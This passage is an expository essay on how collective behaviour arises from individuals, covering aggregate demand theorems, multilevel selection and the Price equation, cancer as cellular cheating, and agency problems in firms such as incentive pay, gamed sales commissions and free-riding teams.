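| Total | 60 sacks, 60 bolts | 63 sacks, 54 bolts |

Total demand for wheat rises when its price rises, because the higher price makes the farmer richer and the farmer prefers wheat. No single rational consumer could have chosen both totals. At the old prices, the pair had $120 between them and chose the first total, though they could have bought the second for $117. At the new prices, both totals cost $180, and they chose the second. As with the Canadian couples, a price change shifts influence from one member to another.

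In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that consumers' rationality places almost no restrictions on their total excess demand, which is the amount of each good they want minus the amount they own. If consumers are rational, total excess demand must change continuously with prices and depend only on relative prices. Its total value must also be zero, because people spend what they earn. For any function that meets these three conditions, there is a group of rational consumers, no more numerous than the goods, whose total excess demand equals that function whenever no price is very close to zero.

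A market of rational consumers may therefore have several equilibrium prices, or prices that move away from equilibrium after a small disturbance. The theorem shows that rationality alone doesn't rule out such behaviour, but not that real markets behave this way, because the proof allows any choice of consumers' tastes and possessions.

Stronger assumptions restore a "representative consumer", a single rational shopper whose purchases match the total. One is that everybody would spend an extra dollar in the same way, however rich they are, so moving money between people doesn't change total demand. A representative consumer can also exist when tastes differ, if each person's share of total income stays fixed and nobody changes the proportions in which they buy goods as they grow richer. The farmer and the weaver would meet both conditions if each owned half of the wheat and half of the cloth.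 Doubling the price of wheat would then reduce their total demand for it from 60 sacks to 58.5. A government could also create a representative consumer by redistributing income after every price change to maximise a fixed weighted sum of everyone's utilities, which is Harsanyi's formula again.

According to Tubaro, the theorem and the random-trader experiment together suggest that individual rationality is neither necessary nor sufficient for regular behaviour in the market as a whole. Orderly behaviour in the aggregate is therefore no evidence that the people or programs producing it are pursuing goals. An observer has to watch them individually to find out whether they are.

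## Selection among cells and among bodies, and how cancer escapes it

Natural selection changes a group's membership, whereas votes, averages and markets combine the members it already has. Members that leave more descendants make up more of the next generation. In animals and plants, selection works at two levels. Bodies compete to leave offspring, and inside each body, cells that divide faster than their neighbours become more common. A line of cells can therefore spread inside a body while ruining that body's chance of leaving offspring.

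### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory, found an equation in the early 1970s that separates the two levels. Suppose a population consists of groups of equal size. Some members of each group are cooperators, who help the group at a cost to themselves, and the rest are cheats, who benefit without helping. For each group, let *z* be the share of cooperators and Δ*z* the change in that share from the members to their descendants. Let *w* be the group's fitness, which is the number of descendants it leaves divided by the average for all groups. The change in the share of cooperators in the whole population is then

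Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*),

where E is an average over the groups. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if groups with more cooperators tend to leave more descendants. As *The Price Equation Program* explains, the covariance is the change due to selection between groups, and the other term is the change due to selection inside them.

The equation follows from the definitions alone. Groups that leave more descendants count for more in the next generation, so the new share of cooperators is E(*w*(*z* + Δ*z*)), or E(*wz*) + E(*w*Δ*z*). Subtracting the old share, E(*z*), gives the change. Since the average of *w* is 1, E(*wz*) − E(*z*) equals E(*wz*) − E(*w*)E(*z*), which is the covariance of *w* and *z*.

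For example, two groups of equal size might start with 90% and 10% cooperators. In both, cheats multiply 10% faster than cooperators, but the first group leaves three times as many descendants as the second.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators before | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Cooperators after | 89.1% | 9.2% | 69.1% |
| Share of all descendants | 75% | 25% | 100% |

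The groups' fitnesses are 1.5 and 0.5, so the covariance is (1.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1)/2 − 0.5 = 0.2. Selection inside the groups contributes (1.5 × −0.0089 + 0.5 × −0.0083)/2, or about −0.009. Cooperators' share of the whole population therefore rises by about 19 percentage points, although their share of each group falls. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

The rise doesn't last if the groups stay separate. If Group 1 keeps its threefold advantage, cooperators peak at about 85% of the population after four generations. By then almost everyone belongs to Group 1, so selection between groups has little effect, while the cheats keep gaining. After 23 generations the cooperators are back to 50%.

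Some critics consider the equation empty because it holds by definition. They compare it to the joke that a football team can win by scoring more goals than its opponents. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, replies that a child learning the game needs that information. A biologist can't use the equation to predict which level of selection will prevail, but can use it to identify which two quantities to compare.

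Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler produced the reversal with living cells (*Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, 2009). They engineered bacteria to release a molecule that switches on resistance to an antibiotic in themselves and in their neighbours. A second strain responded to the molecule but didn't make it. When the researchers grew mixtures of the two strains in the antibiotic, the non-producers grew faster within every mixture, but mixtures with more producers grew larger. Pooling ten mixtures raised the overall share of producers by about 10 percentage points on average.

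The researchers also found a way to keep the producers' share rising. They diluted a mixture so heavily that each new culture had a different composition by chance, let the cultures grow, pooled them and diluted them again. Over several rounds the producers went from 10% of the population to more than 95%. The cultures had to be pooled before they stopped growing, because otherwise those with few producers would have caught up in size and the producer-rich cultures would have lost their advantage.

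### What holds a body together

In these mixtures, selection between groups prevailed but the cheats persisted. A body must suppress internal competition more completely. Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, argues that a group will look designed to maximise its own fitness only if something suppresses nearly all selection within it. Otherwise selection can favour traits that harm the group. This is close to a condition for treating a body as a collective agent, since an observer can predict a cell's behaviour from its body's needs only if competition among the cells has nearly stopped.

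The most powerful safeguard is descent from a single cell. An animal that grows from one fertilised egg starts with no genetic differences among its cells, so selection among them has nothing to act on until new mutations arise. Suppose 10% of a parent's cells carry a mutation that makes them cheat. If each offspring grows from one of those cells at random, 10% of the offspring consist entirely of cheats and the rest have none. The cheats then have no cooperating cells to exploit, and selection between bodies removes them. If each offspring instead grew from 20 random cells, about 88% would start with at least one cheat, and almost all of those would be mixtures in which cheats could spread.

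Single-cell descent also explains how self-sacrifice can evolve. A rule named after the biologist William Hamilton states that selection favours helping if

*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is the cost to the helper's own reproduction, *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *r* is their relatedness. Relatedness is 0 for random members of the population and 1 for genetically identical cells. Inside a body that grew from one cell, *r* is therefore close to 1, and a cell's sacrifice pays whenever its relatives gain more than it loses. Biologists argued for decades over whether relatedness or competition between groups explains cooperation. According to Gardner, Price's equation showed that these are two ways of dividing up the same process.

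Early in development, many animals also set aside a germ line, the cells that will become eggs and sperm. A mutant cell in the liver or skin may multiply, but its descendants can't enter the next generation and normally die with the body. This limits the long-term success of cheating cells, but doesn't stop them from killing their host.

Programmed cell death (apoptosis) removes many of the mutants that do arise. When a cell detects serious damage to its DNA, it can stop dividing, attempt repairs and, if those fail, destroy itself. Bodies also police their cells from outside. Most cells need growth signals from their neighbours before they can divide, and the immune system kills many abnormal ones. Maley, Boddy and colleagues (2025), in *Multicellular cooperation and the hallmarks of cancer*, suggest why such policing was necessary. Free-living cooperators can move away from a cheat, but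 cells fixed in a tissue can't, so the body has to deal with cheats where they are. (A team of AI agents can have rough counterparts of these safeguards, such as starting every agent from the same approved instructions.)

Together, the safeguards work well. People have trillions of cells that could start a cancer, yet they average less than one cancer in a lifetime (Bertolaso and Dieli 2017, *Cancer and intercellular cooperation*).

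### Evolving clusters in a test tube

Animals and plants became multicellular hundreds of millions of years ago, so nobody can observe how selection moved from their cells to their bodies. Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, recreated the early steps with brewer's yeast, which normally lives as single cells. They grew ten populations in shaken tubes. Each day they let the tubes stand for 45 minutes and moved only the bottom hundredth of the liquid to fresh food. After a week they spun the tubes in a centrifuge for a few seconds instead of letting them stand. Clusters sink faster than single cells, so both methods favoured yeast that formed them.

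After 60 transfers, snowflake-shaped clusters dominated all ten populations. They were 34% fitter than single cells under this regime, but seemed to be about 10% less fit without the settling step. They formed because new cells stayed attached to their mother cells. According to *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*, a single mutation causes this, and each piece that breaks off a cluster traces back to one cell. The yeast therefore had a single-cell bottleneck from the beginning, without first having to evolve defences against cheats.

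Ratcliff and colleagues then tested whether selection was acting on whole clusters. They took yeast that already formed snowflake clusters and gave it 5, 15 or 25 minutes to settle before each of 35 further transfers. The yeast given 5 minutes evolved to settle 20% faster than the yeast given 15 or 25. Its clusters also grew to more than twice the ancestral size before reproducing. Delaying reproduction until a cluster reaches a certain size is a trait of the cluster, not of any single cell.

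Some cells also began to die in a way that helped their cluster. Large clusters sink quickly but grow slowly, possibly because their inner cells run short of food. A dead cell makes a weak link where a small branch can break off, so the cluster produces more offspring, which grow faster. In one population, offspring shrank from 40% of their parent's size after 14 transfers to less than 20% after 60, as more cells died. To test whether cell death caused the change, the researchers used a chemical to trigger it in the earlier strain. The share of dying cells rose from 0.2% to 2.7%, and offspring shrank to less than 30% of their parent's size.

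*Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* reports a later experiment in which clusters evolved in all ten populations of a distantly related dairy yeast within ten rounds of selection, although single-celled free-riders persisted. *Proteostatic tuning underpins the evolution of novel multicellular traits* describes a much longer experiment, in which some snowflake yeast became visible to the naked eye over 600 rounds. Their cells grew long and their branches tangled, so clusters that had been weaker than gelatin became as strong as wood. This happened only in populations that grew without oxygen.

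None of this shows that descent from one cell caused the shift to selection among clusters. For that, Pentz, MacGillivray and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles*, compared snowflake yeast with a strain that was almost genetically identical but formed clumps, called flocs, when separate cells stuck together. They evolved 20 populations of each for 24 weeks, selecting every day for both fast growth and fast settling. They then made the evolved yeast compete with its ancestors:

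| | Advantage during growth | Advantage during settling |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflake yeast | 5.5% | 28% |
| Floc yeast | 24% | 3% (not statistically significant) |

On its own, the evolved floc yeast settled 12 times faster than its ancestor, but in competition the two stuck together in the same clumps, so the ancestor sank and survived with it. On a scale where 0 means random mixing and 1 means that every clump contains only one type, evolved flocs averaged 0.06 and snowflakes scored 1. Better clumping barely helped the floc cells responsible for it, and selection improved the cells' own growth instead.

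Single-cell descent also had a disadvantage. A useful new mutation stays confined to a few snowflakes, and chance can easily eliminate all of them, whereas a floc cell's descendants spread through many clumps. In all these experiments the researchers imposed the selection for settling, so the results show how quickly bodies can begin to evolve but not what favoured the first ones in nature.

### Whether a body's fitness is separate from its cells'

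Biologists disagree about what happens to fitness as groups of cells turn into bodies. Richard Michod proposed that a group's fitness is at first proportional to the fitness of its cells but gradually becomes "decoupled" from it, as cells give up some of their own reproduction for the group. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* links this idea to a change in how biologists measure a group's fitness, first by the number of cells it produces and later by the number of new groups.

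An experiment with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* seemed to support Michod. After many generations of selection, groups of the bacteria were more likely to persist and leave offspring, while their cells grew more slowly. But Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022), some of whom ran that experiment, argue in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* that the two measurements covered different periods. The researchers had followed the groups through a full generation but the cells through only part of one.

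Bourrat and colleagues proved that if the mix of group sizes becomes stable, cells and groups have the same fitness over the long run. For example, if bodies continue to average 1,000 cells and the number of bodies doubles in a year, the number of cells must also double. A cell that divides slowly can still leave more descendants in the end if dividing slowly helps its body reproduce.

They distinguish this long-run measure from how fast a line of cells grows inside one body and from how well the same cells would do alone. Either of these can fall while the body's fitness rises. In snowflake yeast, for instance, long cells pack better into a cluster than round cells but do worse alone. Growth inside one body is the right measure for cancer, because it determines which mutant cells take over.

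The proof is convincing, so it's misleading to speak of fitness moving from cells to bodies. But bodies and cells may still have different goals. A snowflake yeast cluster's tendency to delay reproduction predicts what the cluster will do, and we can't find that tendency in any single cell.

Bourrat and colleagues look for a different sign that a body has become an individual: it escapes a trade-off that its cells could not. Cyanobacteria, for example, release oxygen when they capture sunlight, and oxygen disables the enzyme they need to capture nitrogen. Some many-celled species solve the problem by doing the two jobs in different cells.

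### Cancer as cheating

Selection among a body's cells never stops completely, because cells keep mutating as they divide. If a mutation makes a cell divide faster or survive longer, the cell's descendants inherit the mutation and tend to outnumber their neighbours. On this view, cancer is a form of natural selection among the body's cells.

Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015), in *Cancer across the tree of life*, call it cheating when a cell gains an advantage by breaking rules that the other cells follow. They don't mean that the cell has a strategy. They identified five forms of cooperation on which complex bodies depend, and found that cancer breaks each of them:

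| Form of cooperation | Healthy cells | Cancer cells |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting division | Divide only when signals allow it | Divide without these limits |
| Controlled death | Die when damaged or no longer needed | Survive when they should die |
| Division of labour | Specialise in the work of their tissue | Lose their specialised form |
| Sharing resources | Receive food and oxygen through a common supply | Draw in extra blood vessels and use more than their share |
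| Looking after the surroundings | Maintain supporting structures and clear waste | Break down these structures and foul the area with waste |

Maley and colleagues later added a sixth form, staying close together. Cancer cells stop doing this when they leave their tissue and spread (metastasis).

Complex bodies have evolved independently several times, in animals, fungi, plants and seaweeds. Aktipis and colleagues looked for cheating among cells in seven of these lineages, and Maley and colleagues summarise the result as cancer or something like it in all seven. Saguaro cacti, for example, can grow a fan-shaped crest when cells at the tip divide too much. But the survey used a broad definition that included abnormal growths that never invade other tissue, so it is better evidence that cooperation can fail in any complex body than that all complex bodies get cancer in the medical sense.

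### Why whales and elephants aren't full of tumours

If every cell had the same chance of becoming cancerous, large animals would get cancer far more often than small ones. Suppose a small animal has a 2% lifetime risk. An animal with 100 times as many cells would be like 100 small animals, and the chance that all of them avoid cancer is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The large animal's risk would therefore be about 87%, even if it lived no longer than the small one.

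Real animals don't follow this pattern, a puzzle called Peto's paradox after the epidemiologist Richard Peto, who pointed it out in 1977. In Scientific American's *How Evolution Helps Us Understand Cancer and Control It*, Aktipis reports that her group compared records from zoos and veterinary clinics and found essentially the same cancer rates in large, long-lived species as in small, short-lived ones. Some newer comparisons find more cancer in larger species, but far less than expected from their cell numbers.

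The likely explanation is selection between bodies. A lineage can't evolve large bodies if most of them die of cancer before they reproduce, so better defences have to evolve along with size. The gene TP53 is central to these defences and can stop a damaged cell from dividing, start repairs or trigger the cell's death. People normally have two copies of it, and elephants have 40. People with Li-Fraumeni syndrome start life with only one working copy and are extremely prone to cancer.

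Comparisons with the elephant's relatives, such as the woolly mammoth, indicate that this lineage gained copies as its bodies grew larger. In the laboratory, adding the elephant version to bone cancer cells from people and dogs restored some of the functions of TP53 and made more of the cells self-destruct. These findings make it plausible that the extra copies protect elephants from cancer, but don't show how much of that protection comes from them. They aren't the only solution, since humpback whales have extra copies of other genes involved in cell death.

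### Cancers that outlive their bodies

A successful cancer usually destroys itself, because its cells die with their host. Any abilities they evolved are lost, and the next patient's cancer starts over from healthy cells.

A few cancers escape this limit by spreading from one animal to another. Tasmanian devils pass on facial tumours when they bite each other, and dogs pass on a genital tumour when they mate. The tumour cells themselves move to the new host, so they are genetically closer to tumours in other animals than to the animal they live in. The dog cancer began in a single dog several thousand years ago, and its cells have been dividing ever since. Soft-shell clams have a contagious blood-cell cancer, and Aktipis and colleagues note that cancers of this type affect up to 95% of the clams in some populations.

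These cases show that body cells can outlive their original body, and that ordinary cancers die out because they have no route to another host. A separate germ line keeps cancerous body cells out of eggs and sperm, but it can't stop them from infecting another body. Once a line of cancer cells can spread between hosts, selection can improve it over thousands of years, as it does any parasite.

### Smaller goals or older programs

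Some researchers think the cheating account leaves out the most important step, in which a cell loses contact with its neighbours. One is the biologist Michael Levin, who describes tissues as solving problems. Animal cells maintain a voltage across their outer membranes, and many exchange electrical and chemical signals with the cells around them. In *Cancermorphic Computing Toward Multilevel Machine Intelligence*, Moreddu and Levin (2025) argue that these signals store the pattern of a healthy organ and let cells work towards it together. On their account, a cell cut off from this network can pursue only goals as small as those of its single-celled ancestors, and treats the rest of the body as part of its environment.

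Levin's laboratory tested the role of voltage in frogs. When the researchers introduced cancer-causing genes into frog embryos, tumour-like growths formed whose cells had an abnormal voltage. Adding ion channels that counteracted this change reduced the number of growths, even though the genes were still active. In other tadpoles, the researchers altered the voltage of certain cells without adding any cancer gene. Pigment cells then multiplied, changed shape and invaded other tissues, much as they do in melanoma.

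The experiments are good evidence that signals between cells can both cause and suppress cancer-like behaviour without a change in DNA. They don't show that the cells took up an ancestor's goals, since a disturbed growth signal might have the same effects. It is also unclear how far results from tadpoles apply to human tumours that have accumulated mutations for years.

Moreddu and Levin add that today's robots and computers can't develop anything like cancer because their parts are passive and have no significant goals of their own. That is true of computer chips, but less clearly so of a team of AI agents, each of which we can usefully describe as pursuing a goal.

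Bertolaso and Dieli discuss related theories in which the state of the surrounding tissue decides whether a mutation matters. They point out that selection among early precancerous cells has been difficult to demonstrate, and that a single mutation often gives a cell no advantage because other controls compensate. But researchers have also found that selection favours some cancer-related mutations in normal tissue. Bertolaso and Dieli conclude that no single framework is complete.

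In *Cancer tumors as Metazoa 1.0*, the physicist Paul Davies and the astrobiologist Charles Lineweaver propose instead that cancer switches an ancient program back on. They think that our genomes still contain the genes that controlled loose colonies of partly specialised cells about a billion years ago, and that newer genes normally keep these in check. When the newer controls fail, the older program takes over. This would explain how tumours acquire so many useful abilities so quickly, since they wouldn't have to evolve each one from scratch.

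A study by Anna Trigos and her colleagues, which Aktipis describes in Scientific American, gives this idea some support. They estimated the ages of the genes mutated in tumours from more than 9,000 patients. The mutations often damaged genes that help regulate cooperation among cells, and broke links between those genes and older ones dating from single-celled life. But the cheating account predicts much the same result, because a cheating cell has to disable whatever enforces cooperation, and those controls must have evolved after cells did.

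If cancer is a return to an ancestral, single-celled way of life, the return is incomplete. Maley and colleagues note that single-celled organisms adjust their growth to the conditions around them, while cancer cells often keep dividing when food runs short. Doctors may be able to exploit this difference through fasting, which stops healthy cells from dividing and so protects them from chemotherapy drugs that attack dividing cells, while the cancer cells remain exposed.

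### Tumour cells that cooperate

Although cancer cells stop cooperating with the body, they often help one another. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* (Capp, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) describes breast tumours in which one group of cells needed a growth signal that another group produced, so the tumour needed both groups to expand fully. In some brain tumours, mutant cells release signals that make their neighbours divide. Cancer cells can also spread together, and in a study cited by Scientific American, clusters of tumour cells in the blood were 23 to 50 times more likely than single cells to start new tumours.

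Some of this help may be accidental. A cell that attracts blood vessels for its own benefit also feeds the cells beside it, which Capp and colleagues call by-product mutualism. Hamilton's rule may explain other cases, since neighbouring tumour cells are often close relatives. Tumour cells can also reuse cooperative abilities that healthy cells already have. The cycle can then repeat if some tumour cells take the benefits without contributing. These cheats could in theory drive the cooperating tumour cells to extinction.

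All three accounts are consistent with cooperation among tumour cells. On the selection account, cooperation spreads in a tumour for the same reasons as in yeast. Davies and Lineweaver would expect it from a program that once ran colonies, and Moreddu and Levin describe a tumour as an attempt to become multicellular again. The accounts are also partly compatible with one another. A mutation might cut a cell off from its neighbours' signals and release an older pattern of behaviour, and the cell's descendants would then compete with the surrounding cells.

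The two explanations do predict different orders of failure. Davies and Lineweaver expect functions to fail in roughly the reverse of the order in which they evolved, newest first. If selection determines the order, it should depend on what gives cells an advantage in a particular tissue, and so vary between tissues. Researchers could test this by sampling the same tumours repeatedly as they develop. A comparison at one late stage, like the gene-age study, can't show the order.

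Levin's most distinctive prediction is that cells in an established tumour would resume their tissue's normal work, and keep doing it, if researchers restored normal signals and left every mutation in place. If faster-growing mutants kept spreading despite those signals, selection among cells would be the better explanation. Cooperation among tumour cells would point to selection if it came from new mutations that differ from tumour to tumour, but would favour Davies and Lineweaver's ancestral program if it came from the same ancient set of genes switching on together in many kinds of tumour.

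## Pay, authority and bargaining inside firms

Employees can leave a failing firm for another job, whereas ordinary body cells die with their body and so gain nothing lasting by ruining it. Employees also usually know things about their work that their managers don't. Firms therefore try to align employees' goals with their own through pay, orders and negotiation.

In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes meeting this problem in his first job. A Finnish conglomerate with 20 to 30 factories hired him to collect data for a large mathematical model that top management would use to plan investment. The people supplying the data wanted to know which numbers would bring their own factory the most resources. Holmström came to doubt the figures and suggested abandoning the project.

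### Whether a firm has a goal at all

Textbooks usually treat a firm as a single agent that maximises profit. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, objected that a firm is a "legal fiction". The law treats it as an individual, but it really consists of contracts among owners, employees, suppliers, lenders and customers. These people have conflicting objectives, and what the firm does is the equilibrium they reach. Jensen and Meckling compare it to the wheat market, which few people describe as having motives, and think it misleading to ask what a firm's objective should be. (According to *On the Origins, Meaning and Influence of Jensen and Meckling's Definition*, the definition was partly a response to American politics in the early 1970s.)

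Agency theory is about the conflict between a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, which here means someone who acts on another's behalf. Suppose an owner spends $20,000 a year checking on a manager, the manager spends $5,000 on guarantees of good conduct, and the manager's remaining self-serving decisions cost the owner $30,000. The "agency costs" total $55,000. This total isn't evidence that anyone has made a mistake, because preventing the last $30,000 of losses might cost more than it saved. *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025) describes Jensen's central idea as being that people's different interests impose costs, and that different activities suit different forms of organisation because the forms affect those costs differently.

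In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March had also denied that groups have goals, but they expected much less order. They saw the firm as a political coalition whose members keep bargaining and never fully settle their conflicts. For example, a sales department wants large stocks so that no customer has to wait, while a finance department wants small ones. The firm can accommodate both demands by setting an acceptable level for each and dealing with problems as they arise. It might build up its stocks after losing customers and later cut them after running short of cash, without anyone deciding how much a lost customer is worth.

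If a goal is whatever best predicts behaviour, a firm can have one even if it is only a web of contracts. When those contracts keep agency costs low, we can predict the firm fairly well by assuming that it maximises its value, and Jensen and Meckling's argument doesn't rule this out. But if Cyert and March are right about a firm, its priorities depend on which problem came up last, and no single goal will predict its decisions for long. Which description fits better depends partly on how well contracts can align people's interests, which economists have worked out in some detail.

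### The price of motivating one worker

Suppose a worker's output is

*x* = *e* + *ε*,

where *e* is effort and *ε* is luck, which averages zero and has variance *σ*². The employer sees the output but not the effort, and pays a salary *β* plus a share *α* of the output. Effort costs the worker *e*²/2, measured in money. The worker also dislikes risk, to a degree *r*. The job is then worth

*αe* + *β* − *e*²/2 − ½*rα*²*σ*²

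to the worker. The last term is the cost of the risk, which grows with the commission because a larger commission makes pay depend more on luck.

An extra unit of effort earns the worker *α* and costs *e*, so the worker chooses *e* = *α*. The employer, who doesn't mind risk, keeps (1 − *α*)*e* − *β*. Since the salary only moves money from one to the other, the best commission maximises their joint gain,

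*α* − *α*²/2 − ½*rα*²*σ*²,

which gives

*α* = 1/(1 + *rσ*²).

If the worker doesn't mind risk, or luck plays no part, *α* is 1. The worker then keeps everything that extra effort produces, in effect renting the business from the employer, and supplies the efficient effort of 1. If *rσ*² is 1, the best commission is a half. Effort then falls from 1 to 0.5, and the joint gain falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The worker pursues the owner's goal only weakly, even though neither of them has been foolish or dishonest.

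According to what Holmström calls the informativeness principle, an extra measure is worth using if it reveals something about a person's conduct that the existing measures don't. If a good lock makes a burglary less likely but doesn't affect how much a burglar takes, the size of the loss reveals nothing more about the customer's precautions, so an insurer should make customers pay the same fixed amount towards each burglary. The principle also favours comparing workers who face the same luck, although Holmström warns that such comparisons can harm cooperation or lead to collusion.

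### Salespeople who choose their quarter

A constant commission rate is also hard to game. Under a monthly bonus, a salesperson who has already reached the target, or has no hope of reaching it, can save the next sale for the following month. With a constant rate, each sale earns the same commission whenever it happens. Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1987 that a constant rate can be the best contract when workers can see their progress and adjust their effort.

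Software firms commonly do the opposite and raise the commission rate as sales increase. *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2013) gives an example in which the rate is 2% for someone who sells $100,000 of software in a quarter and 25% for someone who sells $8 million. A salesperson can therefore earn more by closing several deals in one quarter than by spreading them out.

Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, measured what it costs one leading vendor when salespeople time deals to raise their commissions. Kwak (2014), in *The Cost of Comp Plans*, describes the data as covering close to 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years. The average deal was worth about $350,000, after an average discount of more than 30%. For each deal, Larkin calculated how much more or less commission the salesperson would have earned by closing it a quarter earlier or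 later. He then estimated how much extra discount the salesperson gave to close it at the more profitable time.

Salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when they had a financial reason to close a deal. This cost the vendor 6–8% of its revenue, or $21,000 to $28,000 on an average-sized deal. Larkin's checks ruled out the possibility that the vendor was deliberately charging customers different prices.

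The estimate leaves out the possible benefits of rising commissions. Kwak points out that they may also make salespeople work harder, by enough to cover the cost of the discounts. Larkin suggested that such commissions might particularly attract overconfident people, who then work harder than their real chances justify. One reader of Kwak's article, with 25 years in the industry, mostly blamed executives chasing quarterly results, arguing that salespeople rarely have the authority to give such large discounts. But that pressure would affect all salespeople at the end of a quarter, so it doesn't easily explain discounts that depend on each person's commission.

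### What happens to work that nobody measures

Most jobs include several tasks, and some are much easier to measure than others. In 1991 Holmström and Milgrom worked out how this affects incentives. Suppose a salesperson can spend each hour either selling or looking after the firm's reputation, and finds both equally tiring. The firm can count sales exactly but can judge reputation only from patchy customer feedback.

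If an hour of selling earns $30 in commission and an hour of care earns $10, the salesperson will spend every hour selling. To get both, the firm has to make them pay equally well. A large reward for reputation would expose the salesperson to a lot of luck, however, because the feedback is so unreliable. The firm therefore has to reduce both rewards. If it can't measure reputation at all and can't do without it, the best commission on sales is zero, even though it can count sales perfectly. A salesperson on a fixed salary has no reason to favour either task and is willing to divide the time as the firm wishes. (The model assumes that people will do some work without a commission.)

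This result depends on the tasks competing for the same time or energy. If selling didn't make care any harder, the firm could set each reward separately, using the formula for one task.

Trouble can also arise when luck plays no part. Suppose a worker can raise measured output by doing real work, *e*₁, or by manipulating the figures, *e*₂. The employer benefits only from the real work. If the two cost the worker *e*₁²/2 and *e*₂²/2, a commission of *α* makes the worker choose *α* of each. The joint gain is

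*α* − *α*²/2 − *α*²/2 = *α* − *α*²,

which is largest, at 0.25, when the commission is a half. A commission of 1 would produce the efficient amount of real work, but the worker would put just as much effort into manipulation and the joint gain would be zero.

Holmström gives the example of Wells Fargo, a bank that strongly rewarded branch managers for selling more products to existing customers. As the targets rose, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. These accounts brought in about $2.6 million, but the bank paid $185 million in penalties, lost its chief executive and badly damaged its reputation. In Atlanta, where schools were under pressure to raise test scores, an investigation found cheating in 44 of 56 schools and held 178 teachers and principals responsible for correcting pupils' answers.

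At the bank, pay led managers to open empty accounts that did not serve the owners' goal of lasting profit and that the managers had no wish to open for their own sake. These examples fit the theory well, but they are weak evidence of how often it applies, because they became famous for going badly wrong. Firms can also avoid the conflict by giving one employee the tasks that are easy to measure, with high commissions, and another employee the rest, on a nearly fixed wage.

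### Ten people who share what they make

Now suppose ten people work together and can observe only their total output, which is the sum of their efforts. Each person's effort *e* again costs *e*²/2. The efficient effort maximises total output minus total cost. One more unit of effort adds 1 to output and costs *e*, so each person should supply 1 unit. The team then produces 10 at a cost of 5, and each member is better off by 0.5.

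If they share the output equally, each member chooses effort to maximise

(*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*₁₀)/10 − *e*²/2.

One more unit of a member's effort still adds 1 to output, but the member receives only a tenth of it. Everyone therefore supplies 0.1, a tenth of the efficient effort. The team produces 1, and each member is better off by only 0.095. All ten would prefer that everyone worked hard, but none has a reason to do so alone.

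Unequal shares don't solve the problem. Each member will supply the efficient effort only if they receive the full value of what that effort adds, but ten people can't each receive the whole of the same extra dollar. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) proved that no rule that always divides the whole output among the members can make the efficient efforts an equilibrium.

*Moral hazard in teams* (Border 2004) sets out the proof. Suppose one member of a ten-person team eases off and output falls slightly. Near the efficient level of effort, easing off saves that member roughly as much as the team loses, so the member's pay must fall by at least that amount to prevent it. Nobody knows who eased off, so the rule must cut everyone's pay by that much. Total pay would then have to fall by about ten times the loss in output, but if the members always share exactly what they produce, it can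 fall only by the loss itself.

The team can prevent free-riding by agreeing to give up money when output falls short. Each member might receive 0.8 if output reaches 10, and nothing otherwise. If the others all supply 1, the last member can do the same and gain 0.3, which is the 0.8 payment minus 0.5 for the effort, or ease off and gain nothing. Someone outside the team has to keep the unpaid money, because otherwise the members would be tempted to share it. Holmström concluded that this gives firms whose owners and workers are at least partly separate an advantage over partnerships.

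This solution is fragile. Everyone doing nothing is also an equilibrium, because anyone who expects the others to do nothing would have to supply all 10 units alone to reach the target. The owner would also profit from quietly spoiling a little of the work, if that were possible. At an output of 10 the owner pays out 8 and keeps 2, but at 9.9 the owner pays nothing and keeps everything.

*Free-riding and Unequal Pay in Symmetric Teams* (Yildirim, 2023) shows that an employer may gain by paying identical people unequally when one person's effort can replace another's. The unequal pay makes one of them a leader who overworks, while the others underwork.

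### Fruit pickers and their friends

In the team problem, one person's effort benefits the others. An employer can reverse this by paying people based on how they compare with their co-workers. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005) studied such a change in *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives*, using a British fruit farm's personnel records.

For the first part of the season, the farm paid each picker a standard hourly wage multiplied by the ratio of the picker's output to the average output in the field. Suppose 40 people pick at the same speed and one of them speeds up by 10%. The average rises by 0.25%, so her pay goes up by about 9.7% and everyone else's goes down by about 0.25%. The farm's wage bill stays the same, so her gain comes from the other 39. If all 40 speed up by 10%, nobody's pay changes.

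Midway through the season, the farm switched to piece rates, which paid pickers for each kilogram regardless of what others picked. The average worker's productivity was at least 50% higher under piece rates. Workers had held back somewhat under relative pay to avoid harming one another, especially when they worked beside friends. Working beside friends made no difference under piece rates.

The pickers probably held back under relative pay because the others would notice anyone who didn't. Bandiera and colleagues found that relative pay slowed workers only when they could see how much the others were picking, and not on a crop tall enough to hide them from one another. Pickers who held back out of kindness to their friends would have done so there too.

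The study compared two parts of one season, so the weather or the pickers' growing experience might account for some of the increase. Neither would easily explain why friendships and visibility mattered under relative pay. The pickers had to some extent become a collective agent, and its goal of a slow, comfortable pace conflicted with the farm's goal.

### When all the owners want profit

A large company may have thousands of owners with different tastes, but under certain conditions they all want it to do the same thing. Suppose a company can choose a project that pays $100 million now or one that pays $110 million in a year, and the interest rate is 5%. The later payment is worth about $104.8 million today. A shareholder who owns 1% of the company and needs money now should still vote for the later project, because it lets her raise about $48,000 more today by selling her shares or borrowing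 against them.

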